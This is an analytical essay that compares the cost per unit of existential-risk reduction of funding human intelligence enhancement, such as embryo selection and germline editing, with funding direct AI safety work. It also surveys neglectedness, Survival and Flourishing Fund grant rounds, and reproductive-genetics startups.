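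The adult route therefore has a small chance of being much faster. At an annual hazard rate of 20 percent, an adult method that worked in ten years would have an 11 percent chance of arriving before AGI, compared with about 1 in 9,400 for enhanced children in year 41.

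## How much risk reduction does a dollar buy on each side?

A one-year speed-up may be worth a lot and still cost too much. To compare enhancement with direct AI safety work, the funder needs to know what each costs per unit of risk reduction. A convenient unit is a 0.01 percentage point drop in existential risk, say from 10 percent to 9.99 percent. A $10 million grant that lowers the risk by 0.002 points costs $50 million per 0.01 points.

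Writers on the EA Forum call 0.01 percentage points of risk a basis point. Some count in microdooms instead. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make a basis point. *.01% Fund* proposed a fund for projects that would each lower the risk by at least one basis point. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives on average, without counting anyone unborn. Funders who disagree about how many people might live in the future can still compare grants by how much each one reduces the risk.

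### What people would pay

In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), Linchuan Zhang asked forum readers how much they would pay to reduce risk by 0.01 percentage points. He thought funders should pay about $100 million if they trust the estimate, and perhaps $300 million if the grant is also urgent, but he leaned against paying $1 billion. He worked out the price implied by one project that people had recently come round to funding. A year later he called the numbers "relatively off-the-cuff" and worried that others would base large decisions on them.

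His readers' answers ran from $34 million into the tens of billions. One reader multiplied 0.01 percent of seven billion people by $5,000, roughly what it costs the best global health charities to save a life, and got $3.5 billion. Another guessed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports AI safety, do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants. That gave $34–340 million, though the reader warned that this was the wrong way to work it out.

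Most of these answers are about what risk reduction is worth, which can be far more than it costs. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) compares this to buying headphones. Someone willing to pay $6,000 for a good pair still shouldn't, because excellent ones cost under $500. A funder choosing between two ways to lower AI risk should likewise look for the cheapest 0.01 points of risk reduction.

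Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers what a whole society should spend. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

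Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent rise in spending, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Cautious inputs give 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent. Solving the full model with Jones's central inputs gives 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The average over 10 million simulations is 8.1 percent. A third of them give zero, because the risk is tiny or spending barely reduces it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's minimum as 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

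None of this helps evaluate a particular grant, because Jones assumes the effect of spending instead of measuring it. In the central case, spending a full year's GDP removes a quarter of a 1 percent risk, or about $1.2 trillion per 0.01 percentage points. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* who had seen only a summary of Jones's paper rightly asked what it assumed about risk reduction per dollar. The central result also looks too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and removes 0.33 percentage points of risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP at Jones's valuation of life. Giving weight to future generations could close that gap.

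### What direct work achieves

NunoSempere wrote the thresholds essay for SoGive, a charity evaluator, several years before posting it. The essay divides the AI safety field's total cost by the risk the field has removed. If 2,000 people have worked for five years at $100,000 a year each, the field has cost $1 billion. If their work has lowered the risk by 0.4 points, each 0.01-point reduction has cost $25 million.

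The full model uses ranges: 300 to 10,000 people, $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, three to seven years, and a reduction of 0.01 to 2 points. The result runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of $26.7 million. The reduction is the least certain input. NunoSempere was sure it was below 5 points and thought 2 was a reasonable upper limit, while SoGive suspected it could be higher.

For a funder who wants the most risk reduction on average, the median is too pessimistic. Suppose research is equally likely to cost $5 million or $500 million per 0.01 points. A $5 million grant then buys either 0.01 or 0.0001 points, or about 0.005 on average, so 0.01 points effectively costs about $10 million. Averaging NunoSempere's results this way gives $7.4 million per 0.01 points. An enhancement estimate that multiplies probabilities is also an average, so it should be compared with this figure.

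But that figure describes the field's past, and the next dollar probably reduces risk by less. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* allows for this by assuming that the risk removed grows with the logarithm of the workforce and that 100,000 people would remove 20 percentage points. Under that model, one more person in a field of 350 averts 49 microdooms. A version with constant returns, in which growing to 10,000 people removes 10 points, gives 10 microdooms per additional person. The author calls the models "extremely naive". By September 2025 the field had grown to about 1,100 people, and at that size the logarithmic model gives about 16 microdooms per additional person. At that rate, if a career costs $1 million (ten years at $100,000), removing 0.01 percentage points of risk (100 microdooms) costs a little over $6 million.

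*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a newer attempt by a first-year university student from April 2026, assumes that each doubling of the research done so far lowers the risk by 5 percent of its current level. The 5 percent comes from a forum comment, and the student says nobody has measured it. The post puts the field's total at roughly 15,000 researcher-years, so doubling it would cost $1.5 billion at $100,000 per researcher-year.

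The student originally put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.75 percent and attributed that figure to a group of forecasters. One of them replied that the group's estimate was 25 percent. If the risk is 25 percent, doubling the research removes 1.25 percentage points, at $12 million per 0.01 points, compared with $400 million per 0.01 points if the risk is 0.75 percent. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

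In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, modelled the benefits of training programmes without estimating their effect on existential risk. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which count a year of work for more if the researcher is abler or the topic more relevant. Per million dollars, the models give 140 such years for a top university's student group and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, which had broader aims than AI safety. They give 29,000 for a social event at a machine-learning conference, but that event cost $5,200, and a million dollars would pay for about 190 of them, more than could be useful.

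If these research years are worth the same as the student's, reducing risk by 0.01 points takes about 120 research years, assuming a 25 percent risk. The student group then costs under $1 million per 0.01-point reduction, and the Atlas Fellowship about $26 million. These figures combine one guess with another, but they suggest that the choice of programme matters as much as the choice of cause.

The centre also treats research as losing 20 percent of its value for each year it is delayed, because early work can shape a young field. At that rate, a year of research done 40 years from now is worth about 1/7,500 of a year done today. The centre didn't intend this rate for such long delays, but even at 5 percent a year, research in year 40 is worth an eighth as much. An enhanced researcher would have to be at least eight times as productive as a researcher today to make up for the delay.

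*Introducing Impact List* describes a website that ranks donors by how much good their donations do, using estimates that language models draw mostly from existing research. According to a commenter, the site's figure for AI safety is $1.2 million per microdoom (a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of doom), or $120 million per 0.01 percentage points. The site doesn't separate average from marginal effects.

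The estimates for governance work are the weakest. The Center for AI Safety's models assign no value to work by politicians or lobbyists. A commenter on SoGive's *Thresholds 1* guesses that work to slow AI down could easily cost as little as $1 million per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. If a year of alignment research removes one percentage point of risk, as guessed in the previous section, a $10 million campaign with a 1 percent chance of delaying AGI by a year would cost $10 million per 0.01 points. Very few campaigns of this kind have finished, so it is hard to tell whether 1 percent is too high.

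| Estimate for direct work | Method | Cost per 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, median | The field's cost divided by its guessed effect | $27 million |
| NunoSempere, average reduction per dollar | The same | $7 million |
| *Microdooms averted*, updated to 1,100 people | Logarithmic returns, $1 million a career | $6 million |
| *What is the expected value*, 25% risk | 5% less risk per doubling of research | $12 million |
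| *What is the expected value*, 0.75% risk | The same | $400 million |
| *Impact List* | Language models' reading of existing research | $120 million |
| Commenter on *Thresholds 1* | A guess about slowing AI | $1 million |

Most of the estimates lie between $5 million and $150 million. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rest on the same few guesses from the same forum. Better estimates may exist unpublished. A commenter on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* says that large funders have little reason to publish their analyses, because they will get their money anyway and publishing exposes them to criticism.

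All the estimates also assume that the work helps. NunoSempere worries that the safety community drew attention to how powerful AI could be, and notes that people close to that community were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If direct work has a 10 percent chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, the average benefit falls by a fifth. If the chance is 40 percent, the average benefit falls by four-fifths, and the same expected reduction in risk costs five times as much.

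### Why cost per IQ point is the wrong measure

The easiest figures to find for enhancement are in IQ points. A commenter on *New cause area* wrote, without giving a source, that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that campaigns against lead paint, raises IQ for less than $1 a point, and doubted that anything could beat it. Benson-Tilsen replied that lead removal would be a fantastic intervention if the figure is right, but that he mainly wants more exceptionally clever people, and that the same lead can be removed only once.

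His point is about the shape of the bell curve. At $1 a point, $10 million could raise two million children by 5 points each. Compare that with raising 1,000 children by 50 points each, roughly Benson-Tilsen's estimate for strong reprogenetics. If both groups start with an average IQ of 100 and the usual spread, and everyone in a group gains equally, the results are:

| | Two million children gain 5 points | 1,000 children gain 50 points |
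|---|---|---|
| Total IQ points gained | 10 million | 50,000 |
| Extra people above 160 | About 180 | About 250 |
| Extra people above 190 | 0.013 | 3.8 |
| Extra people above 205 | 0.00002 | 0.12 |

Lead removal gains 200 times as many points in total, but the second programme yields 300 times as many people above 190. Cost per point is therefore a very poor guide to the supply of exceptional researchers. The two programmes yield nearly the same number of people at 160, which is a problem for advocates of enhancement. If people at that level can solve alignment, cheap public health measures could produce about as many of them. The case for strong enhancement depends on needing people far above 160, where the curve is least reliable.

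Cost-benefit work on embryo selection has a similar problem. Branwen's essay values an extra IQ point mainly by how much it adds to a person's earnings. Parents can use that estimate to decide whether selection is worth the fee, but it doesn't help predict whether the child will reduce AI risk.

### Pricing enhancement

In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen says his ten-year speed-up would lower existential risk by "like a percentage point or something", but he doesn't say what it would cost. If a programme could achieve that for $1 billion, each 0.01-point reduction would cost $10 million. Some supporters of a broader programme of "mind enhancement", which includes drugs and brain stimulation for people alive today, have guessed at reductions of 0.1 to 1 percentage points, but they don't give a matching budget either.

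A rough price needs four numbers. The ones here are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them:

- The grant costs $10 million.
- It has a 10 percent chance of bringing strong enhancement forward by a year, from year 40 to year 39.
- The year is worth the chance that AGI would have arrived in it, which depends on the hazard rate h.
- Enhanced people who arrive before AGI have a 10 percent chance of being enough to prevent a catastrophe.

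At a hazard rate of 5 percent, the year is worth 0.95^39 − 0.95^40, or 0.68 percentage points. Multiplying that by the two 10 percent chances gives 0.0068 points, at a cost of $15 million per 0.01 points. At a hazard rate of 20 percent, the year is worth 0.0033 points before the same multiplication, and the cost rises to about $3 billion per 0.01 points.

NunoSempere's essay gives two thresholds for judging these prices. If everyone who funds existential-risk work spent all their money and eliminated the risk, they would pay about $5.4 million per 0.01 percentage points, so a funder should eagerly accept anything cheaper. The upper threshold is about $3 billion per 0.01 points, the price of a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for decades and cuts the risk from 100 percent to zero. NunoSempere would definitely not fund anything more expensive. Enhancement is a reasonable candidate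 at a 5 percent hazard rate and reaches the upper threshold at 20 percent.

### Which input matters most

Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others as above. The hazard rate is 5 percent unless a row changes it.

| Input | Favourable value | Price | Unfavourable value | Price | Unfavourable ÷ favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | 2% | $11 million | 20% | $3 billion | 270 |
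| Chance that enhanced people are enough | 50% | $3 million | 1% | $150 million | 50 |
| Chance of gaining a year | 30% | $5 million | 1% | $150 million | 30 |
| Cost of the grant | $3 million | $4 million | $30 million | $44 million | 10 |
| Arrival without the grant | Year 25 | $7 million | Year 50 | $25 million | 4 |

The hazard rate affects the price most because it compounds over 39 years, while a tenfold error in the cost or in either probability changes the price only tenfold. The hazard rate also determines how much the arrival date matters. At 20 percent a year, moving the arrival from year 25 to year 50 raises the price from about $106 million to $28 billion.

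A funder can consult forecasts about the hazard rate, but she has much less evidence for the two 10 percent chances, which could easily be too high. The first implies that $100 million buys a year on average, but the hardest steps in the field are biological problems that more money may not solve any faster. If both chances are 1 percent, the price at a 5 percent hazard rate is $1.5 billion.

Since she doesn't know the hazard rate either, she should use the mixture of fast and slow worlds from the previous section, which gives a price of $54 million. Cutting the slow world's weight from 20 to 5 percent raises the price to about $205 million.

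Adult enhancement does better in this calculation if it has the same chances of success as enhancement for children. At a hazard rate of 20 percent, bringing an adult method forward from year 20 to year 19 would cost $35 million per 0.01 points, compared with $3 billion for children. A funder who expects AGI soon could therefore prefer an adult project even if it were 80 times less likely to bring its method forward by a year.

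### Setting the two prices side by side

The figures of $54 million for enhancement and $7 million or $27 million for direct work aren't directly comparable, because they rest on different assumptions about AI. The enhancement figure assumes that AGI is certain to end in catastrophe unless enhanced people prevent it. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, enhancement removes a quarter as much risk and costs $216 million per 0.01 points. The student's method gives $12 million for direct work at the same risk, so enhancement costs 18 times as much.

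Raising the assumed risk to 100 percent cuts the cost of both options to a quarter, $54 million for enhancement and $3 million for direct work, so direct work is still 18 times cheaper. If research removes a fixed fraction of whatever risk there is, the chance of catastrophe doesn't affect this ratio, and greater fear of AI is not in itself a reason to prefer enhancement.

The comparison depends much more on how far additional alignment research reduces the risk. With the mixture of fast and slow worlds, the two options break even if doubling all alignment research to date would remove about 0.3 percent of the risk, compared with the student's estimate of 5 percent. The break-even point is about 1 percent at a constant hazard rate of 5 percent. At a constant 20 percent, it falls to 0.005 percent, so almost any useful alignment research is a better buy.

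Benson-Tilsen's view that more resources for alignment "basically" don't help would put his estimate below 0.3 percent, so he can consistently prefer enhancement. Someone who thinks doubling the research would remove even 1 percent of the risk should fund the research, unless she also thinks that AGI is probably decades away or that enhancement is much more likely to succeed than these inputs assume.

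## How neglected is enhancement, and what would a grant change?

Benson-Tilsen asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working on speeding up enhancement. Most people would pick the third, but the three numbers come from different ways of counting.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of 1,100 full-time staff, about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. A reader replied that the count left out dozens of organisations and was probably much too low. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a second-hand compilation, reports annual growth of 21 percent in technical work and 30 percent in governance. At those rates, the count would reach nearly 1,400 by late 2026. The compilation also cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of "several thousand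 people", which includes researchers at AI companies and universities. So 3,000 is a fair number for everyone who works on AI risk, but 300 looks low for the people working on regulation.

"The third" is nearly literal. Benson-Tilsen's fundraising page on Manifund, *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, lists him and his co-founder Rachel Reid as the whole team of the Berkeley Genomics Project. But over 100 people, including scientists and entrepreneurs, came to the project's summit in June 2025, and many thousands of biologists work on technology that enhancement needs. You get three only if you count just the people who set out to speed up strong enhancement, and 3,000 only if you include academics who study AI safety alongside other things. Enhancement looks very neglected if you count both fields narrowly, but hardly neglected if you count both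 widely.

### What neglect is worth

Under 80,000 Hours' logarithmic rule, spending x dollars on a problem does w × ln x units of good. The weight w combines how much a solution is worth with how readily money produces one. The next dollar adds

w ÷ x

The next dollar is therefore better spent on enhancement when enhancement's weight divided by its spending is greater than the same ratio for direct work. If direct work gets 100 times as much money, enhancement's weight only has to be more than 1 percent of direct work's.

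This test is harder to pass than it sounds, because the weight has to reflect everything that makes enhancement a long shot, including the decades of waiting and the chance that AGI comes first. At the illustrative prices in the previous section, direct work is 18 times cheaper per unit of risk removed. Combining that with a hundredfold gap in spending gives a weight of 1/1,800, or about 0.06 percent.

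The funder should account for neglect in the grant's chance of success, rather than as a separate adjustment to those prices. If the first dollars in an empty field go especially far, the funder should estimate that a $10 million grant has more than a 10 percent chance of bringing the technology forward by a year. Even if that chance were 100 percent, enhancement would cost 1.8 times as much as direct work.

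The formula also breaks down near zero. It gives every doubling the same value, so going from $1 to $2 counts as much as going from $50 million to $100 million, which can't be right for laboratory science. Suppose enhancement gets $5 million and direct work gets $500 million. Suppose also that enhancement research yields nothing until its funding reaches $20 million, the amount a laboratory needs for staff, equipment and animals, and yields w × ln(x ÷ 20) above that, with x in millions. Adding $1 million to current funding then achieves nothing, although the simple formula values it at about 0.2w. A donor who raises the total to $50 million gets 0.92w for $45 million, or 0.02w per million. To match direct work per dollar, enhancement then needs a weight of about 10 percent of direct work's, instead of 1 percent.

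A donor with less than $15 million would be betting that others will supply the rest. But some projects, such as a statistical study or a technical review, can produce useful results for well under a million dollars.

### How much each side gets

EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. The figure is second-hand and old, but plausible, since employing 1,100 people at $100,000 each would cost $110 million. A single call for proposals can now offer more than all known philanthropic funding for enhancement. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call that closed in October 2026, offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

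The clearest grant for enhancement before 2026 came from Jaan Tallinn. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations, including $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 recipients by what they do and estimates that $29.4 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. Fertility is among the causes that shared most of the rest, and Ovelle Bio seems to be the fertility recipient. If so, AI work got 44 times as much as Ovelle Bio from the same donor.

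The table applies the formula to these numbers, taking the middle of each range.

| Comparison | Direct work | Enhancement | Ratio | Weight at which enhancement breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on Benson-Tilsen's numbers | 3,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| People, counted narrowly | 1,100 | 2 | 550 | 0.2% |
| Philanthropy, before Tallinn's 2026 enhancement round | $120 million | $0.67 million | 180 | 0.6% |
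| Philanthropy, with that round | $120 million | $3 million | 40 | 2.5% |

The money rows leave out small gifts to enhancement and any growth in AI-safety funding since 2024. If direct work now gets twice as much money, the break-even weights in those rows halve. The last two rows still show how quickly a tiny field becomes less neglected. One donor's round multiplies known spending by four or five, which in the model cuts the value of the next dollar to less than a quarter of what it was.

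New wealth from AI companies has the opposite effect. Many of their founders and employees are now rich, and some want to fund safety work. If their gifts raised direct spending tenfold, the next dollar of direct work would do a tenth as much good, and the break-even weight in the last row would fall from 2.5 to 0.25 percent.

The companies' joint giving has been too small to do that. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropists in late 2023. Donations from personal fortunes could be far larger, but their size and timing are uncertain.

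It's also unclear how much more money direct work can use. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends organisations to other donors for funding beyond what Tallinn gave them, which suggests that good projects could still use more money last year. But Coefficient Giving is running a call for founders, Project Tailwind, because its staff have a list of high-priority projects and need exceptional people to start them. Given this need for founders and the shortage of mentors that Teichman found, returns in direct work could fall faster than logarithmically if a lot of money arrived at once.

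A funder who expects that flood has a reason to pay now for things the new donors will avoid. Enhancement is one candidate, since its association with eugenics puts many donors off, but it competes with every other unpopular idea for reducing AI risk.

### Tallinn's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund took applications for its round on human self-enhancement and empowerment until 8 July 2026. Charities and companies could apply, and companies could ask for a grant or an investment. Independent researchers needed a charity to sponsor them. To be sure of consideration, an applicant also needed a "speculation grant", a quick payment approved by someone Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust. Over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

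The fund then uses a method called the S-Process. Each evaluator, or "recommender", estimates how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. Suppose a recommender thinks each $100,000 given to a laboratory would do 10 units of good up to $200,000 and 3 units after that, while each $100,000 given to a rival project would always do 5. That recommender's money goes to the laboratory until it has $200,000, and then to the rival. Recommenders revise their estimates as they discuss them with one another. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of deferring to each recommender, and software combines his estimates with theirs. In 2025 he could also adjust the final amounts.

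Funders need this kind of marginal reasoning, but in the 2026 round it covers only choices within the theme. Only the theme's own recommenders review its applications, and the organisers set its budget of $2–4 million in advance, so nobody in the process had to decide whether a dollar should go to an egg-making laboratory rather than an alignment team.

The 2025 grant to Ovelle Bio is better evidence on that question, even though it was smaller. That year all the applicants competed in one round, and the six recommenders on its main track directed $559,000 to the company while also assessing dozens of AI-safety groups. One of the six was Nate Soares, who favours enhancement, though the published figures don't show how much each recommender directed. At least some evaluators who were also considering AI-safety projects thought that a few hundred thousand dollars would do more good at Ovelle,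 but they didn't think the same of several million.

Benson-Tilsen is a recommender for the 2026 round, so he is judging applications in a field that he promotes and raises money for. He does not have the final say, because the other recommenders and Tallinn also influence the decisions, and he told applicants in advance what he was looking for. The field is so small that anyone who understands the proposals probably has a stake in them.

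The larger problem is that few people can check his judgement. On Manifund, a donor who gave $7,000 to the Berkeley Genomics Project reported "deferring fairly hard" on the technical picture. They guessed that enhancement would halve existential risk if it worked in time, but worried that someone slightly cleverer than John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the last century, might choose to build dangerous AI.

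Benson-Tilsen's preference for reprogenetics could also shape the round, and he isn't very interested in projects that would yield a small gain at best. That could count against adult enhancement, which a funder with short timelines would most want to explore. He did invite applications from people who disagree with him, so the list of grants will show how far the round went beyond his view.

The fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November 2026 and to pay the grants by the end of March 2027, but it does not appear to have published a list by 5 December. The total could well exceed $4 million. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the 2025 round and every round from late 2022 through 2024 paid out more than the organisers had estimated. An earlier themed round, on security features for AI hardware, was expected to distribute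 $1–4 million and distributed $4.1 million.

### Isn't the good science already funded?

Stem-cell biologists, geneticists and fertility doctors would continue their work without AI-risk money. Governments and research funders also pay for biobanks, the collections of DNA and health records used to develop genetic scores. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* answers "No and yes" to whether the work is neglected. Large fields and several companies already work on sequencing, gene editing and embryo selection, and the project can't speed up that work and doesn't plan to. The neglected part is the next stage of the technology, which is too speculative for companies and too controversial for many academics.

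Benson-Tilsen's *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics* explains why each kind of funder might leave a gap. Government money comes with restrictions and has recently been cut. Venture investors worry about regulation, or find the science too far from a product. Philanthropists worry about their reputations. Academics and companies tend to neglect shared resources such as datasets and cell lines, which bring little profit or prestige.

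Benson-Tilsen also concedes a lot to the objection in his list. He writes that it is hard for an outsider to accelerate the field, that more genetics research is mostly not crucial, and that gene editing is so large that he doubts he could find many useful gaps in it. The projects that remain are fairly narrow. The second and third columns below are partly inference, since he doesn't assess each project this way.

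| Gap | Why others may leave it | What a grant could change |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether genetic effects on ability keep adding up at the very top | Clinics sell small gains and don't need to know | Early warning if strong enhancement won't work |
| Sorting single chromosomes and combining chosen ones in an egg | Ordinary fertility treatment has no use for it | Years saved on a step that mainly enhancement needs |
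| Maps of epigenetic marks in developing human and primate eggs and sperm | A shared good that earns little | A modest speed-up for everyone making eggs from stem cells |
| Growing cells for months with fewer mutations | Others have reasons to fund it, since cell therapies also need healthy cells | Probably little |
| Independent checks on companies' genetic scores | Companies gain little from a referee | Less fraud and more trust, but hardly any speed |

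The chromosome work shows what a real gap looks like. A sperm or egg carries 23 chromosomes, and embryo selection has to take or leave each set as a whole. If a laboratory could pick the best of ten copies of each chromosome separately, the gain would be up to √23, or about 4.8, times as large as from picking the best of ten whole sets. (That is the figure if every chromosome contributes equally to the variation.)

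To do this, the laboratory would have to isolate chromosomes in tiny droplets, identify them without breaking them, and merge the chosen ones. One experiment on the list would inject 23 loose human chromosomes into an egg to see whether a normal nucleus forms around them. Fertility clinics have little reason to pay for that, because natural sperm deliver the chromosomes already packed together.

The mutation problem is at least as serious, but the case for a grant to solve it is weaker. Benson-Tilsen estimates that cells in culture pick up at least one single-letter DNA change at each division, and perhaps three or more. A 20-year-old man's sperm might carry a couple of dozen new mutations, while stem cells grown for several months might carry hundreds. Many methods of strong enhancement require months of growth, so somebody has to solve this, but patients and companies have their own reasons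 to want a solution.

### When a gap matters

Funding a neglected project brings enhancement forward only if the other necessary technologies would be ready sooner. Suppose mainstream laboratories will make eggs from stem cells in 15 years, and chromosome selection, which is neglected, will take 20 at its present pace. A grant that speeds up the eggs by five years gains nothing, because parents still have to wait for chromosome selection. A grant that speeds up chromosome selection by five years brings enhancement forward by all five. If the two dates were reversed, the grant for chromosome selection would gain nothing. Nobody knows which technology will be ready first, so a lack of other funding isn't enough to show that a grant would bring enhancement forward.

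In the previous section, a $10 million grant had a 10 percent chance of gaining a year. Getting close to that might take a 50 percent chance that the project is the bottleneck, a 30 percent chance that it succeeds, and a 60 percent chance that nobody else would have done it in time. These invented figures multiply to 9 percent. With the same mixture of fast and slow worlds as before, reducing risk by 0.01 percentage points then costs about $60 million.

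If the same money goes to a well-funded field, where the chance that nobody else would have done the work is 10 percent, the product drops to 1.5 percent and the price rises to $360 million. So most of the good science is already funded, as the objection says, but some of it isn't, and a funder who can't tell which is which would do badly.

Direct work has the same problem, since a good AI-safety group can approach many donors. But some gifts to direct work bring in matching funds, whereas Ovelle Bio's grant had no match. In 2025 Tallinn pledged about $9.7 million on the condition that other donors gave too, including nearly $1.4 million for MIRI. A one-for-one match doubles the amount MIRI receives from a donor's gift, although the net gain is smaller if Tallinn would have spent unclaimed money on other safety groups.

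Enhancement projects have fewer alternative donors than AI safety projects do. When Benson-Tilsen began raising money on Manifund, he was living on his savings and the project had received no funding. Donors have since covered the minimum that the Berkeley Genomics Project needs to keep operating, so a new gift would pay for expansion. Benson-Tilsen says his plan could fail if there isn't much philanthropic money to find and companies can't reach the goal by selling products. In that case, a small grant meant to attract larger ones would achieve little.

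On this evidence, the best gap to fund looks like the cheapest one, which is testing whether genetic effects on intelligence keep adding up beyond four standard deviations above the mean. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this. A biobank of 500,000 randomly chosen people would contain only about 16 above that level, so researchers would have to deliberately recruit exceptionally able people, much as the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth did. No study could test the effects at an IQ of 205, but one could find out whether they are already weakening among the most able people alive.

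If such a study cost $1 million and had a 25 percent chance of preventing a $50 million programme that was bound to fail, it would save $12.5 million on average, which a funder could then spend on alignment research. It would save money only if somebody would otherwise have spent the $50 million.

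## Who has invested in gene-editing and embryo-screening companies since 2023?

Private investors have put far more into reproductive genetics than philanthropists have. Preventive and Nucleus Genomics alone have raised about $62 million, roughly 15 to 30 times what Jaan Tallinn planned to give to enhancement in his 2026 round. Parents can already pay screening companies to rank their embryos, but the companies that want to edit an embryo's DNA have no product yet.

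| Company | Founders | Known backers | Money raised | Stated aim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive (editing) | Lucas Harrington and others | Sam Altman, Oliver Mulherin, Brian Armstrong | About $30 million | Disease | Research stage |
| Bootstrap Bio (editing) | Chase Denecke, Ben Korpan | Malcolm and Simone Collins | No public total | Disease and desirable traits, openly including intelligence | Closed in late 2025 |
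| Manhattan Genomics (editing) | Cathy Tie, Eriona Hysolli | Undisclosed | No public total | Disease | Stopped work at the end of 2025 |
| Origin Genomics (editing) | Cathy Tie | None named at launch | No public total | Severe inherited disease | Launched in March 2026, research only |
| Orchid (screening) | Noor Siddiqui | Silicon Valley investors | No confirmed total | Disease, with no IQ score | Selling |
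| Nucleus Genomics (screening) | Kian Sadeghi | Founders Fund | About $32 million | Disease and traits, including IQ | Selling, and contesting an advertising ruling |
| Herasight (screening) | Not confirmed | Silicon Valley investors | No confirmed total | Disease, with an IQ score | Selling |

Altman runs OpenAI, Mulherin is his husband, and Armstrong co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Mother Jones (2026) and Business Standard (2025), which cites the Wall Street Journal, both put Preventive's funding at $30 million. Business Standard also names Founders Fund founder Peter Thiel and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian as investors in a group of screening companies that includes Orchid, Nucleus and Herasight, but doesn't specify who backed which company. Sourcery's interview with Nucleus's founder, *Nucleus Launches First Genetically Optimized Embryo*, puts that company's total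 funding at $32 million.

Mother Jones cites a market-research firm's figure that $36.5 billion flowed into start-ups of this kind in 2024. That is almost 600 times what Preventive and Nucleus have raised together, so it almost certainly covers a much wider industry.

### Why Bootstrap Bio closed

Bootstrap is the only company in the table whose founders publicly gave AI risk as a reason for the work. In a widely read 2023 essay, Denecke and Korpan wrote that a "very limited number of people" were clever enough to protect the world from dangerous AGI, and that they were particularly interested in whether gene editing could raise intelligence. They then wanted to edit the brains of adults, which would have helped researchers who are already alive. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that by June 2025 the company, then about 18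 months old, was working on embryos instead.

Biology probably explains much of the change. An adult brain has around 86 billion neurons, and the editing machinery would have to reach a large share of them. An embryo starts as one cell, so an edit made at that stage passes to every cell in the body.

The change had two large drawbacks, though. It added the 20 years or more that a child needs to grow up and train. It also took the company out of a field where regulators allow human trials. Doctors have tested gene therapies in patients since the early 1990s and first tried to edit genes inside a patient's body in 2017. But no American regulator will consider a trial that starts a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

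Denecke told Mother Jones that Bootstrap shut down for lack of funding. The company had no legal product in the United States and a goal that many investors would not want to be associated with. Its early investors included Malcolm and Simone Collins, the best-known campaigners for higher birth rates, who attract a lot of publicity and criticism. In September 2025 a grand jury indicted the company's former chief science officer on a charge of attempted sex trafficking of a child, and the case was still open in spring 2026. The indictment came only a few months before the company shut down, but no public evidence shows that it affected fundraising.

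The comparison between Bootstrap and Preventive is too weak to show that investors will fund disease prevention but not intelligence enhancement. Preventive has a co-founder who trained in CRISPR, the standard gene-editing tool, and worked with its Nobel-winning co-inventor, Jennifer Doudna. That background may also have attracted investors. Manhattan Genomics failed even though its message was only about disease.

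### Manhattan Genomics and Origin Genomics

Tie founded Manhattan with Hysolli, the former head of biological sciences at Colossal Biosciences, which tries to bring back extinct animals. Manhattan announced a team of advisers, including a prominent fertility doctor, on 30 October 2025, but about two months later it had stopped work. A news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of heritable gene editing, attributes the closures of Manhattan and Bootstrap to money problems and internal conflict.

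At Manhattan, the conflict is better documented than the money problems. Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* summarises Tie's interview with Endpoints News, a biotech publication. Tie spoke of "co-founder conflict". Hysolli said they had split over an entity Tie set up in the Cayman Islands, which Tie described as a corporate governance issue.

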